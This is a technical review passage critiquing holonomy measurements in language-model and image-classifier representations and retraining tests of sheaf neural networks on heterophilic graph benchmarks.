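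That value can be nonzero. Suppose each cluster has only one coordinate, along (1, 0) in cluster u and along (0.6, 0.8) in cluster v. Suppose also that the border activations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two directions have a positive dot product, so P = 1. The activations are 1 and −1 in u's coordinate but −0.2 and 0.2 in v's, so the regression slope is negative and Q = −1. Shearing is then 1, its maximum, even though all the data lie in a flat plane. This happens because each cluster keeps only some of the directions.

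The average holonomy is reproducible. It stayed between 0.537 and 0.576 when Javidnia used 64 to 256 clusters and 16 or 32 coordinates, and between 0.545 and 0.558 across repeated runs with new random seeds. This rules out a lucky setting as the explanation, but not a systematic artefact, which would be just as stable.

### Defects in different coordinate systems

A more serious problem concerns the definition of the edge defect. Q takes a vector from cluster u to cluster v, and Pᵀ takes it back, so g = PᵀQ maps u's space to itself. If we change the coordinates by a rotation or reflection U_u in u and U_v in v, then

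Q becomes U_v Q U_uᵀ, P becomes U_v P U_uᵀ, and g becomes U_u g U_uᵀ.

U_v cancels out of g, but the paper's theorem assumes that g becomes U_v g U_uᵀ when the coordinates change, which is the rule for a map from u to v. The loop product therefore multiplies matrices that act in different clusters' spaces, and its size depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinates in each space.

An example with three clusters, each with two coordinates, shows the effect. If the defects around the loop are rotations by 20 degrees in cluster 1, 20 degrees in cluster 2 and −40 degrees in cluster 3, their product is the identity and D = 0. As in Grant and Wang's grid of layers, the software could just as well have reversed one axis, say in cluster 2. The defect there would then be a rotation by −20 degrees, the product would be a rotation by −40 degrees, and D would be 0.48, even though the model and the clusters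 are the same.

If the software follows the printed definitions, the reported mean of 0.554 includes an unknown contribution from such choices. The spanning-tree check cannot detect this, because it succeeds for any rotations. Multiplying the fitted maps Q themselves around the loop would fix the problem and give a proper holonomy, since each change of coordinates then cancels between one map and the next. Cohomology would not help much here. With Q as the maps of a sheaf on this graph, H1 has dimension at least 32 × (173 − 90) = 2,656 for any model, and even small fitting errors will usually reduce H0 to zero.

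### Holonomy in image classifiers

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, study loops of inputs instead of loops of clusters. They move an image around a small circle in pixel space and try to measure how much the surrounding activations twist. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Place twelve points on a circle around a test image.
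2. For each step from one point to the next, take the midpoint of the two activations and find the nearest activations in a pool of 2,048 images (192 neighbours in the main CIFAR-10 experiments).
3. Use these neighbours as the cloud for both ends of the step, subtract their weighted average, and keep the leading directions.
4. Find the rotation that best aligns the first cloud with the second.
5. Multiply the twelve rotations and measure the distance of the product from the identity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

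The difficulty is that the third step sets X = Y, where X and Y are the point clouds at the two ends, so the fourth step aligns a set of points with itself. The best rotation is then the identity. The paper's formula gives the same result. It defines the rotation as UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀWY and W contains positive weights. When Y = X, XᵀWX is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If the cloud also spans all the directions kept, U and V are equal and UVᵀ is the identity. For example, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 2) and weights of 1, XᵀWX is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, so UVᵀ is the identity.

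As printed, the method therefore gives zero holonomy for every network and every loop, apart from rounding error. The paper's proof that networks without nonlinearities have zero holonomy relies on X = Y, which holds for all networks, so the proof applies equally to nonlinear ones. The theorem that holonomy vanishes as the circle shrinks is trivially true, because the holonomy is zero for a circle of any size. The paper also proves that the result is unchanged by a rotation of the activations, or by any invertible linear change followed by full whitening (rescaling to equal variance in all directions). These proofs are sound, but they add little here because the result is always zero.

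The main text and the appendix give the same formula, and according to the appendix, the algorithm's "steps and symbols match the code." Most of the reported values are also the size that rounding would produce. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual default in deep learning software, has a relative accuracy of about one ten-millionth.

| Measurement | Reported holonomy, in millionths |
|---|---|
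| Same image at every point of the loop | 0.31 |
| Network without nonlinearities, in the appendix | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers, four training methods | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| MNIST classifier, first hidden layer | 0.64 |
| MNIST classifier, second hidden layer | 2.86 |
| Small network that treats shifted images almost alike | 0.84 |
| Small network with pooling, which does not | 299 |
| MNIST classifier, separate neighbours at each end | 222,000 |

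A loop that never leaves the starting image should give a value of zero, so any other value is numerical error. The paper's estimates of this error range from 0.04 millionths in the main text to 0.31 millionths in the appendix. The CIFAR-10 values are close to the higher estimate. The largest, 0.47 millionths, corresponds to a rotation of only about 0.00005 degrees.

Two results in the table are clearly above the floor even though the clouds are supposedly identical. The value for the second hidden layer is about nine times the self-loop value, and the value for the network with pooling is almost a thousand times the self-loop value. The software may differ from the printed algorithm in these cases, or the cause may be rounding error, which is amplified when a cloud is very thin in some directions. If the spread differs by a factor of 50 between directions, the entries of XᵀWX differ by a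 factor of 2,500, which can turn an error of 10⁻⁷ into one of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Rounding alone could then make values near the floor differ systematically between networks, without any rotation along a path.

The last row does compare different clouds, but the neighbours at the two ends are separate lists of images. Nothing pairs the tenth image on one list with the tenth on the other, so the fitted rotation has no clear meaning. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis treat the high value as an error that shared neighbours prevent, but according to the printed formula, shared neighbours also prevent any signal. One could instead apply the same small changes to the image at each end of a step and pair the activations by the change that produced them. A network without nonlinearities would still have zero holonomy, but a nonlinear one could have nonzero holonomy.

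### The link to robustness

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also report that holonomy predicts robustness. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers using four methods, with five random seeds each. Across the four methods' averages, holonomy correlated at 0.94 with accuracy under a standard attack that slightly alters pixels.

The correlation depends almost entirely on one method, adversarial training, which trains networks on attacked images. The correlation is 0.94 across all four methods but 0.27 without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks also classified 68% of attacked images correctly but only 12% of unaltered ones, where guessing would give 10%. Attacks are supposed to make images harder to classify, so these results suggest a fault in the training or the evaluation.

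The paper's analysis of the 20 individual networks is less favourable than its headline result. After adjusting for accuracy on unaltered images, holonomy's correlations with accuracy under two attacks were 0.22 and 0.28, and its correlation with accuracy on blurred or noisy images was 0.03. None of the corresponding regression coefficients was significant. Even if the estimator worked as intended, these data would not show that holonomy adds to what accuracy on unaltered images predicts.

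### Small loops inside a language model

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) shows that a measurement of this kind can pass a test it would fail if it reflected only rounding error. Richards draws small circles in the activation space of layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and follows their effect on layer 13. Each circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions. The next layer bends this plane into a curved surface, and Richards carries a vector around the image of the circle on that surface, like the arrow on the globe. The score is the vector's rotation divided by the enclosed area.

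For small loops on a smooth surface, the rotation should grow in proportion to the area, and so to the square of the radius. Richards checked this on eight loops at three radii and found exponents from 1.989 to 2.005. A constant numerical error would have given an exponent near 0.

Richards predicted that planes spanned by meaningful directions would have more curvature. The test compared planes spanned by two sparse autoencoder features that were active on the text with planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature, using 390 activations and an analysis fixed in advance. The planes with two active features had 26% less holonomy (95% confidence interval: 14% to 36% less), the opposite of what Richards predicted.

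The cause of the difference is still unknown. The comparison planes also contain an active feature, and Richards moved the centres of the circles, typically by more than ten times their radius, to match the planes on another property. In addition, the formula for the angle is exact only if layer 13 keeps the two directions perpendicular and equally long. If the layer stretches one direction twice as much as the other, the formula gives 1.25 times the true angle. A difference in stretching between the two kinds of plane could produce part of the 26%. Richards found that distortion of the carried vectors explained up to 40% of the variation in the difference, although that measure of distortion includes the rotation itself. Measuring the angle in coordinates that correct for the stretching would remove the bias.

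### Controls and a behavioural test

For the cluster atlas, the most informative null control would again be random points with matched covariance, clustered and fitted in the same way. These points have no curvature, so their holonomy would show how much of the measured holonomy comes from noise and from keeping only 32 coordinates. Another control would keep the size of the mismatch on each edge but randomize its direction. If the average holonomy stayed the same, the loops would contain no information beyond that in the individual edges.

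The result should also not depend on the analyst's choice of graph. Even when the edges stay the same, an average over 84 independent loops depends on which spanning tree defines them. In a square with one diagonal, for example, one tree gives two triangles and another gives a triangle and the outer square. Longer loops also accumulate more fitting error, so a fair comparison needs loops of equal length, preferably from several clusterings.

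Neither the atlas study nor Richards tests whether holonomy affects what a model does. In *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?*, Grover and Bourgerie (2026) intervene on networks that contain explicit rotation maps and conclude that their interventions do not isolate holonomy as the mechanism. A language model has no such maps to replace, but one could still test for an effect on its behaviour by taking a steering direction that works in one cluster and carrying it to a distant cluster along two routes. If the loop they form has high holonomy, the two resulting vectors should differ in how well they steer the model there. If they work equally well, the measured holonomy has no consequence for that behaviour.

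## Retraining tests of networks that learn a sheaf

A sheaf neural network works on a graph, such as web pages joined by links, and usually predicts a label for each node. Unlike a language model, it has restriction maps, which it learns and uses at each layer to spread features between neighbouring nodes. Researchers can therefore alter the sheaf in a trained network, or train a second network without a learned sheaf, and compare the predictions.

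### One step of sheaf diffusion

In its simplest form, a diffusion step moves the vector x_v at node v to

x_v − η Σ F_(v,e)ᵀ (F_(v,e) x_v − F_(u,e) x_u),

where the sum runs over the edges e that join v to a neighbour u, and η is the step size. For all nodes together this is x − ηLx, where L is the sheaf Laplacian, so small steps reduce the total disagreement. Actual networks also normalize L, multiply by learned weights and apply a nonlinear function. A small learned function computes each restriction map from the features at the two ends of the edge.

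Suppose two neighbours belong to different classes and have the values 1 and −0.6. With identity maps and η = 1/2, both move to their average, 0.2. If one of the two restriction maps multiplies by −1 instead, they move to 0.8 and −0.8. The maps send these to the same value on the edge, but the neighbours' own values still differ.

This is the usual argument for using sheaves on heterophilic graphs, where neighbours tend to have different labels. Many layers of ordinary averaging can make all connected nodes look alike, a problem called oversmoothing.

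### The theorems and benchmarks of 2022

*Neural Sheaf Diffusion* provided a theory and the first results on real graphs. If diffusion with a fixed sheaf runs forever, it projects the starting features onto H0, apart from a rescaling by node degree. Whether the classes can then be separated depends on H0.

The paper proves that on a connected graph with two classes of equal size and edges only between the classes, one-dimensional stalks with the same map at both ends of each edge cannot separate the classes, whatever the starting features. On any connected graph with two classes, diffusion separates them for almost all starting features if the map is −1 at every node of one class and 1 at every node of the other. Every loop crosses between the classes an even number of times, so the signs cancel and there is no holonomy. H0 keeps its dimension of 1, but its assignments now have opposite signs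 in the two classes. With three or more classes, one-dimensional stalks are never enough, but diagonal maps suffice if the stalk dimension is at least the number of classes.

These theorems prove that a suitable sheaf exists, but constructing it requires the class of every node, which is what the network must predict. They also concern what happens after infinitely many steps. In the graph with edges only between classes, one full step of ordinary averaging gives each node the average features of the other class, so the classes swap average features and remain easy to separate. The paper acknowledges that ordinary networks with few layers can do well on such graphs.

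On real data, the new networks ranked first on five of six highly heterophilic benchmarks and in the top three on eight of all nine benchmarks. On Texas, a graph of 183 web pages, the best version reached 85.95% accuracy and a standard graph convolutional network reached 55.14%. However, a plain network that ignored the links reached 80.81%, so most of the gap arose because averaging hurt the standard network's accuracy. Each Texas test set contains only about 37 pages, so one page changes the accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

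### Fixing every map to the identity

Hernandez Caralt, Gonzalez i Catala and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Learnable Sheaf Laplacians*, introduced a natural control. Their Identity Sheaf Network has the same architecture but fixes every restriction map to the identity. (For Squirrel and Chameleon, two of the five benchmarks, a fixed setting alters one entry of the combined map on each edge, but the network still learns no maps.)

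They compared the identity network's accuracy with published results for eight kinds of sheaf network on five heterophilic graphs. Four results were unavailable, which left 36 comparisons. The difference was within one standard deviation in 30 of them, and the identity network was clearly better in five. Learned maps were clearly better in only one, on Squirrel, where the best version of Neural Sheaf Diffusion scored 56.34% and the identity network 53.27%.

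One standard deviation is a loose criterion. On Cornell it was 5.4 points, so a learned sheaf could have scored five points higher and still counted as comparable. The results still rule out a large and consistent advantage on these benchmarks.

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues suggest that neighbours with different labels do little harm if each class has its own typical mix of neighbours. They measure this with the gain, which for classes k and t is the length of √d_k m_k − √d_t m_t, where d_k is the average degree of class k and m_k lists the shares of its neighbours in each class. If there are two classes and every node has four neighbours, all from the other class, the gain is the length of (0, 2) − (2, 0), or 2.83. If both classes have the same mix and the same average degree, the gain is zero.

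The smallest gain between any two classes ranged from 0.54 to 0.98 across the five graphs, well above the threshold of 0.2 used for "good" heterophily. But the original theory set the threshold at 1, which would make all five graphs mixed cases. The explanation is plausible but depends on the lower threshold.

They also checked whether trained networks behave as the diffusion theory predicts. If a sheaf network moved its features towards H0, the disagreement energy under the learned maps, divided by the squared length of the features, should approach zero, while the same ratio under identity maps should stay higher. In the trained networks, the ratio was generally higher under the learned maps than under identity maps. These networks had at most five layers, so the result does not contradict a theorem about infinite diffusion, but it does mean that the theorem explains their accuracy poorly.

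### Learned, relied upon and necessary

An identity network that does well does not tell us whether a trained sheaf network ignores its maps. Liu (2026), in *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?*, separates three properties:

- Maps are learned if training changes the weights that produce them.
- Maps are relied upon if replacing them in a trained network, with all other weights frozen, lowers its score.
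- Maps are necessary if the full model beats every alternative in a specified set after each has been trained from scratch.

A network can rely on maps that the task does not need. For example, two neighbours might send a node the same class signal, the first as (1, 0) and the second, whose coordinates are rotated by 90 degrees, as (0, 1). For the other class, both vectors have the opposite sign. Restriction maps that undo the rotation make the average (1, 0) or (−1, 0), depending on the class, and the classifier learns to read the first coordinate.

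If we replace the maps with the identity, the average becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the frozen classifier can use only half the signal. A retrained classifier can use the diagonal direction, where the signal has length 0.71. Liu proves that with normally distributed noise the accuracy is Φ(cm), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, c is the signal-to-noise ratio after alignment, and m is the length of signal the classifier can use. For c = 2, accuracy is 97.7% with the maps, 84.1% with the identity and the frozen classifier, and 92.1% with the identity and a retrained classifier. If the second neighbour's coordinates had been rotated by 180 degrees, the two signals would have cancelled and no classifier could have recovered the class without the maps.

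Liu simulated this with eight neighbours. When each neighbour's signal was rotated 34 degrees further than the previous one, maps fitted to the true rotations gave 100% accuracy. Replacing them with identity maps reduced accuracy to 14.9%, far worse than guessing, because the average signal pointed away from the direction the classifier used. Retraining with identity maps raised it to 98.8%. With 45-degree steps, the eight signals cancelled, and accuracy with identity maps stayed at chance even after retraining.

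In another experiment, the networks learned their maps from class labels alone. Even when there was no rotation to correct, replacing the learned maps with the identity reduced average accuracy from 99.8% to 77.3%. A classifier trained with identity maps scored 99.9%, so the first classifier had come to depend on learned maps that the task did not require.

### Frozen and retrained networks on five graphs

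Liu then tested an eight-layer sheaf network with eight-dimensional stalks on five larger heterophilic graphs, using ten training/validation/test splits of each. Roman-Empire represents a Wikipedia article, with words as nodes and their syntactic roles as labels. Minesweeper is a regular grid. The other three graphs come from Amazon purchases, a question-answering site and a crowdsourcing platform.

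For each of the 50 trained networks, Liu replaced all maps with the identity or shuffled them between edges. Liu also trained seven alternatives from scratch, including:

- identity maps, with or without extra weights at the nodes to match the full model's size
- diagonal maps
- one shared pair of maps for all edges in a layer
- learned maps randomly reassigned to edges, either once or afresh at every pass through the network.

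The table gives accuracy for the first two datasets and AUROC for the others. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive node receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Dataset | Full model | Loss from identity maps, frozen | Loss from shuffling, frozen | Identity maps, retrained | Best retrained alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 0.845 | 0.323 | 0.260 | 0.774 | 0.816 (diagonal) |
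| Amazon-Ratings | 0.478 | 0.237 | 0.126 | 0.431 | 0.476 (reassigned every pass) |
| Questions | 0.772 | 0.122 | 0.025 | 0.730 | 0.776 (reassigned once) |
| Tolokers | 0.846 | 0.194 | 0.094 | 0.841 | 0.849 (reassigned every pass) |
| Minesweeper | 0.935 | 0.371 | 0.110 | 0.945 | 0.948 (one shared pair) |

Both interventions lowered the score of all 50 networks. Yet the size of the frozen loss says little about the value of the maps. Minesweeper has the largest loss from inserting identity maps, 0.371, but a network trained with identity maps from the start beats the full model. A single shared pair per layer does better still, with 1,024 map parameters instead of 132,096. Across the five datasets, the rank correlation between the frozen loss from identity maps and the full model's advantage over a retrained identity network is −0.1. (Five datasets with two different metrics are too few for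 a precise estimate.)

On Roman-Empire, the full model beats the next-best model, which uses diagonal maps, by 2.87 percentage points. Randomly reassigned maps do much worse, so it matters which map belongs to which edge. This makes sense for grammar, since the syntactic roles of the two words on an edge, taken in order, explain about half the variation in the combined maps that carry features from one word to the other.

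Amazon-Ratings, Questions and Tolokers are intermediate cases. Networks whose maps were moved to random edges at every pass came within 0.003 of the full model on all three, but networks with a single shared pair of maps did clearly worse on Amazon-Ratings and Questions. On those two datasets, a varied set of maps seems to help even when the maps are not tied to particular edges, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each map describes a relation between two nodes.

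Liu's experiments also qualify the earlier result for identity maps. Retrained identity networks lost 7.0 points on Roman-Empire, 4.7 on Amazon-Ratings and 0.042 AUROC on Questions, so a learned sheaf outperforms fixed identity maps on these graphs.

Whether learned maps count as necessary also depends on the rest of the network. Liu repeated part of the test with the original Neural Sheaf Diffusion design at its standard learning rate. On Roman-Empire, identity maps with extra weights at the nodes then beat the learned maps on all ten splits. One of the full models collapsed during training, but the medians also differed widely (0.803 versus 0.758). The two experiments differed in both the diffusion rule and how Liu chose the learning rate, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

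### Holonomy in a triangle-counting network

Grover and Bourgerie trained sheaf networks with rotation maps to count the triangles in a graph, and also found that the networks relied on the maps more than they needed to. The average rotation around a triangle grew from 0.02 radians with 30 training graphs to 0.78 radians (about 45 degrees) with 3,000. With 1,000 training graphs, replacing the maps after training increased the mean squared error by 1.5 to 2.0. The targets were standardized, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

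Networks trained with identity maps could do better than those with learned rotations. Larger rotations were not associated with better counting, and they also developed in networks that failed to learn to count on random graphs.

An idealized calculation in the same paper helps explain why the rotation is unnecessary. A vector that takes three steps around a triangle returns to its starting node, and the sum over both directions is the original vector multiplied by 2 cos θ, where θ is the holonomy angle. Identity maps have no holonomy but give a factor of 2, the largest possible, so the triangle still leaves a signal. At 90 degrees the factor is zero.

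### What reliance means for interpretability

Most interventions on language models are frozen tests, in which the network is not retrained after the change. The removal of the sine and cosine directions from Prieto and colleagues' modular addition networks was also a frozen test. Accuracy collapsed, which is strong evidence that those networks rely on the circle but does not show that the task requires one. Showing that would require training a network that cannot form a circle but is free to learn another solution.

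Reliance is still the right property to test when explaining a particular model. The harmful maps on Minesweeper help produce those trained networks' answers, so an explanation that left them out would be wrong. Retraining matters for broader claims, such as that a structure is useful for a task or that other networks will also develop it.

Measuring the learned structure alone gives weaker evidence than either test. The combined maps varied least between edges on Questions, yet sharing one pair of maps there lowered AUROC by 0.043. They varied more than twice as much on Minesweeper, where sharing improved the score. Different maps can also give identical predictions. If a linear classifier is applied directly to the messages, 30 of the 36 independent directions in which a 6-by-6 map can change have no effect on the output. Liu found that nonlinear classifiers can remove this freedom, so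 it may be smaller in a full network.

### Which properties of the maps help

*Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks* (Fiorini, Coppola and Liò, 2026) tested sheaf networks on graphs or parts of graphs that were absent from training. Its 1,890 experiments on 14 datasets mostly compared designs under a reduced training budget. Unrestricted maps and diagonal maps each did better than orthogonal maps on 13 datasets. The type of map explained 12.2% of the variation in scores, all the sheaf-specific choices together explained 21.1%, and ordinary components such as residual connections and dropout explained 26.7%.

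Holonomy has its clearest meaning for orthogonal maps, because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Their poor results suggest that much of the benefit of learned maps comes from something simpler than holonomy. Fiorini and colleagues propose that diagonal and unrestricted maps can weaken an unhelpful neighbour's message, which orthogonal maps cannot do. Larger stalks also helped, but no more on large graphs than on small ones, so they probably add general capacity.

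The study did not retrain the same networks with identity maps. The closest comparison is GIN+, a conventional graph network whose basic layer is similar to that of the Identity Sheaf Network. GIN+ has better published scores than the best sheaf network on nine of the 12 datasets with full results, an equal score on one and worse scores on two. Learned maps may still improve a particular sheaf design, but no sheaf network matched the strongest competitor on any dataset.

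In *A Bochner–Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians, Curvature and Neural Sheaf Diffusion*, Guadagnuolo, Borgi and colleagues (2026) investigated why identity maps do so well. They split the sheaf Laplacian into a diffusion part and a local part called the Forman term. For one-dimensional stalks, an edge with the map a at one node and b at the other contributes a² − |ab| to the Forman term at the first node. If a = 2 and b = 1, the contributions at the two nodes are 2 and −1. With identity maps, both are zero.

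In networks with unrestricted maps and a normalized Laplacian, training moved the Forman terms closer to those of the ordinary normalized graph Laplacian. The average distance between them in the last layer fell from 0.41 to 0.25, although the maps stayed far from the identity. Guadagnuolo and colleagues suggest that this local resemblance may explain why networks with identity maps perform similarly.

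Liu's results do not fit this explanation well. Identity maps lose 7 points on Roman-Empire, which follows the pattern of resemblance, and do well on Minesweeper and Tolokers, which are exceptions to it. The two studies used different sheaf networks, so comparing them is not a direct test. The Forman term also does not depend on signs when stalks are one-dimensional, so the maps of −1 and 1 that separate two classes in the 2022 theorem have the same Forman terms as identity maps.

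The decomposition also gives each node a score called conviction. Hiding the input features of the 10% of training nodes with the highest conviction reduced a trained network's performance above chance by 2.18%, compared with 0.43% for random nodes. The network was not retrained, so the score identifies the nodes a trained network relies on, but a network trained without them might do almost as well.

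### H0 in the theory, H1 almost nowhere

The cohomology in this work is nearly always H0, the space that sheaf diffusion converges to. *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the dimension of H0 for a single sheaf does not measure how well a network resists oversmoothing. *Oversmoothing as Representation Degeneracy in Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2026) studies whether training favours restriction maps that are too simple, and adds penalties to keep the maps balanced.

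Sheaf networks seldom compute H1. Guadagnuolo and colleagues prove an upper bound on its dimension for sheaves with nonnegative curvature on certain higher-dimensional complexes, but their network experiments use only the Laplacian on nodes. On an ordinary graph, the dimension of H1 would give no information beyond the dimension of H0. For example, Roman-Empire has 22,662 nodes and 32,927 edges, so with eight-dimensional stalks the dimension of H1 is always 82,120 more than that of H0, whether the maps are learned, shuffled or fixed to the identity.
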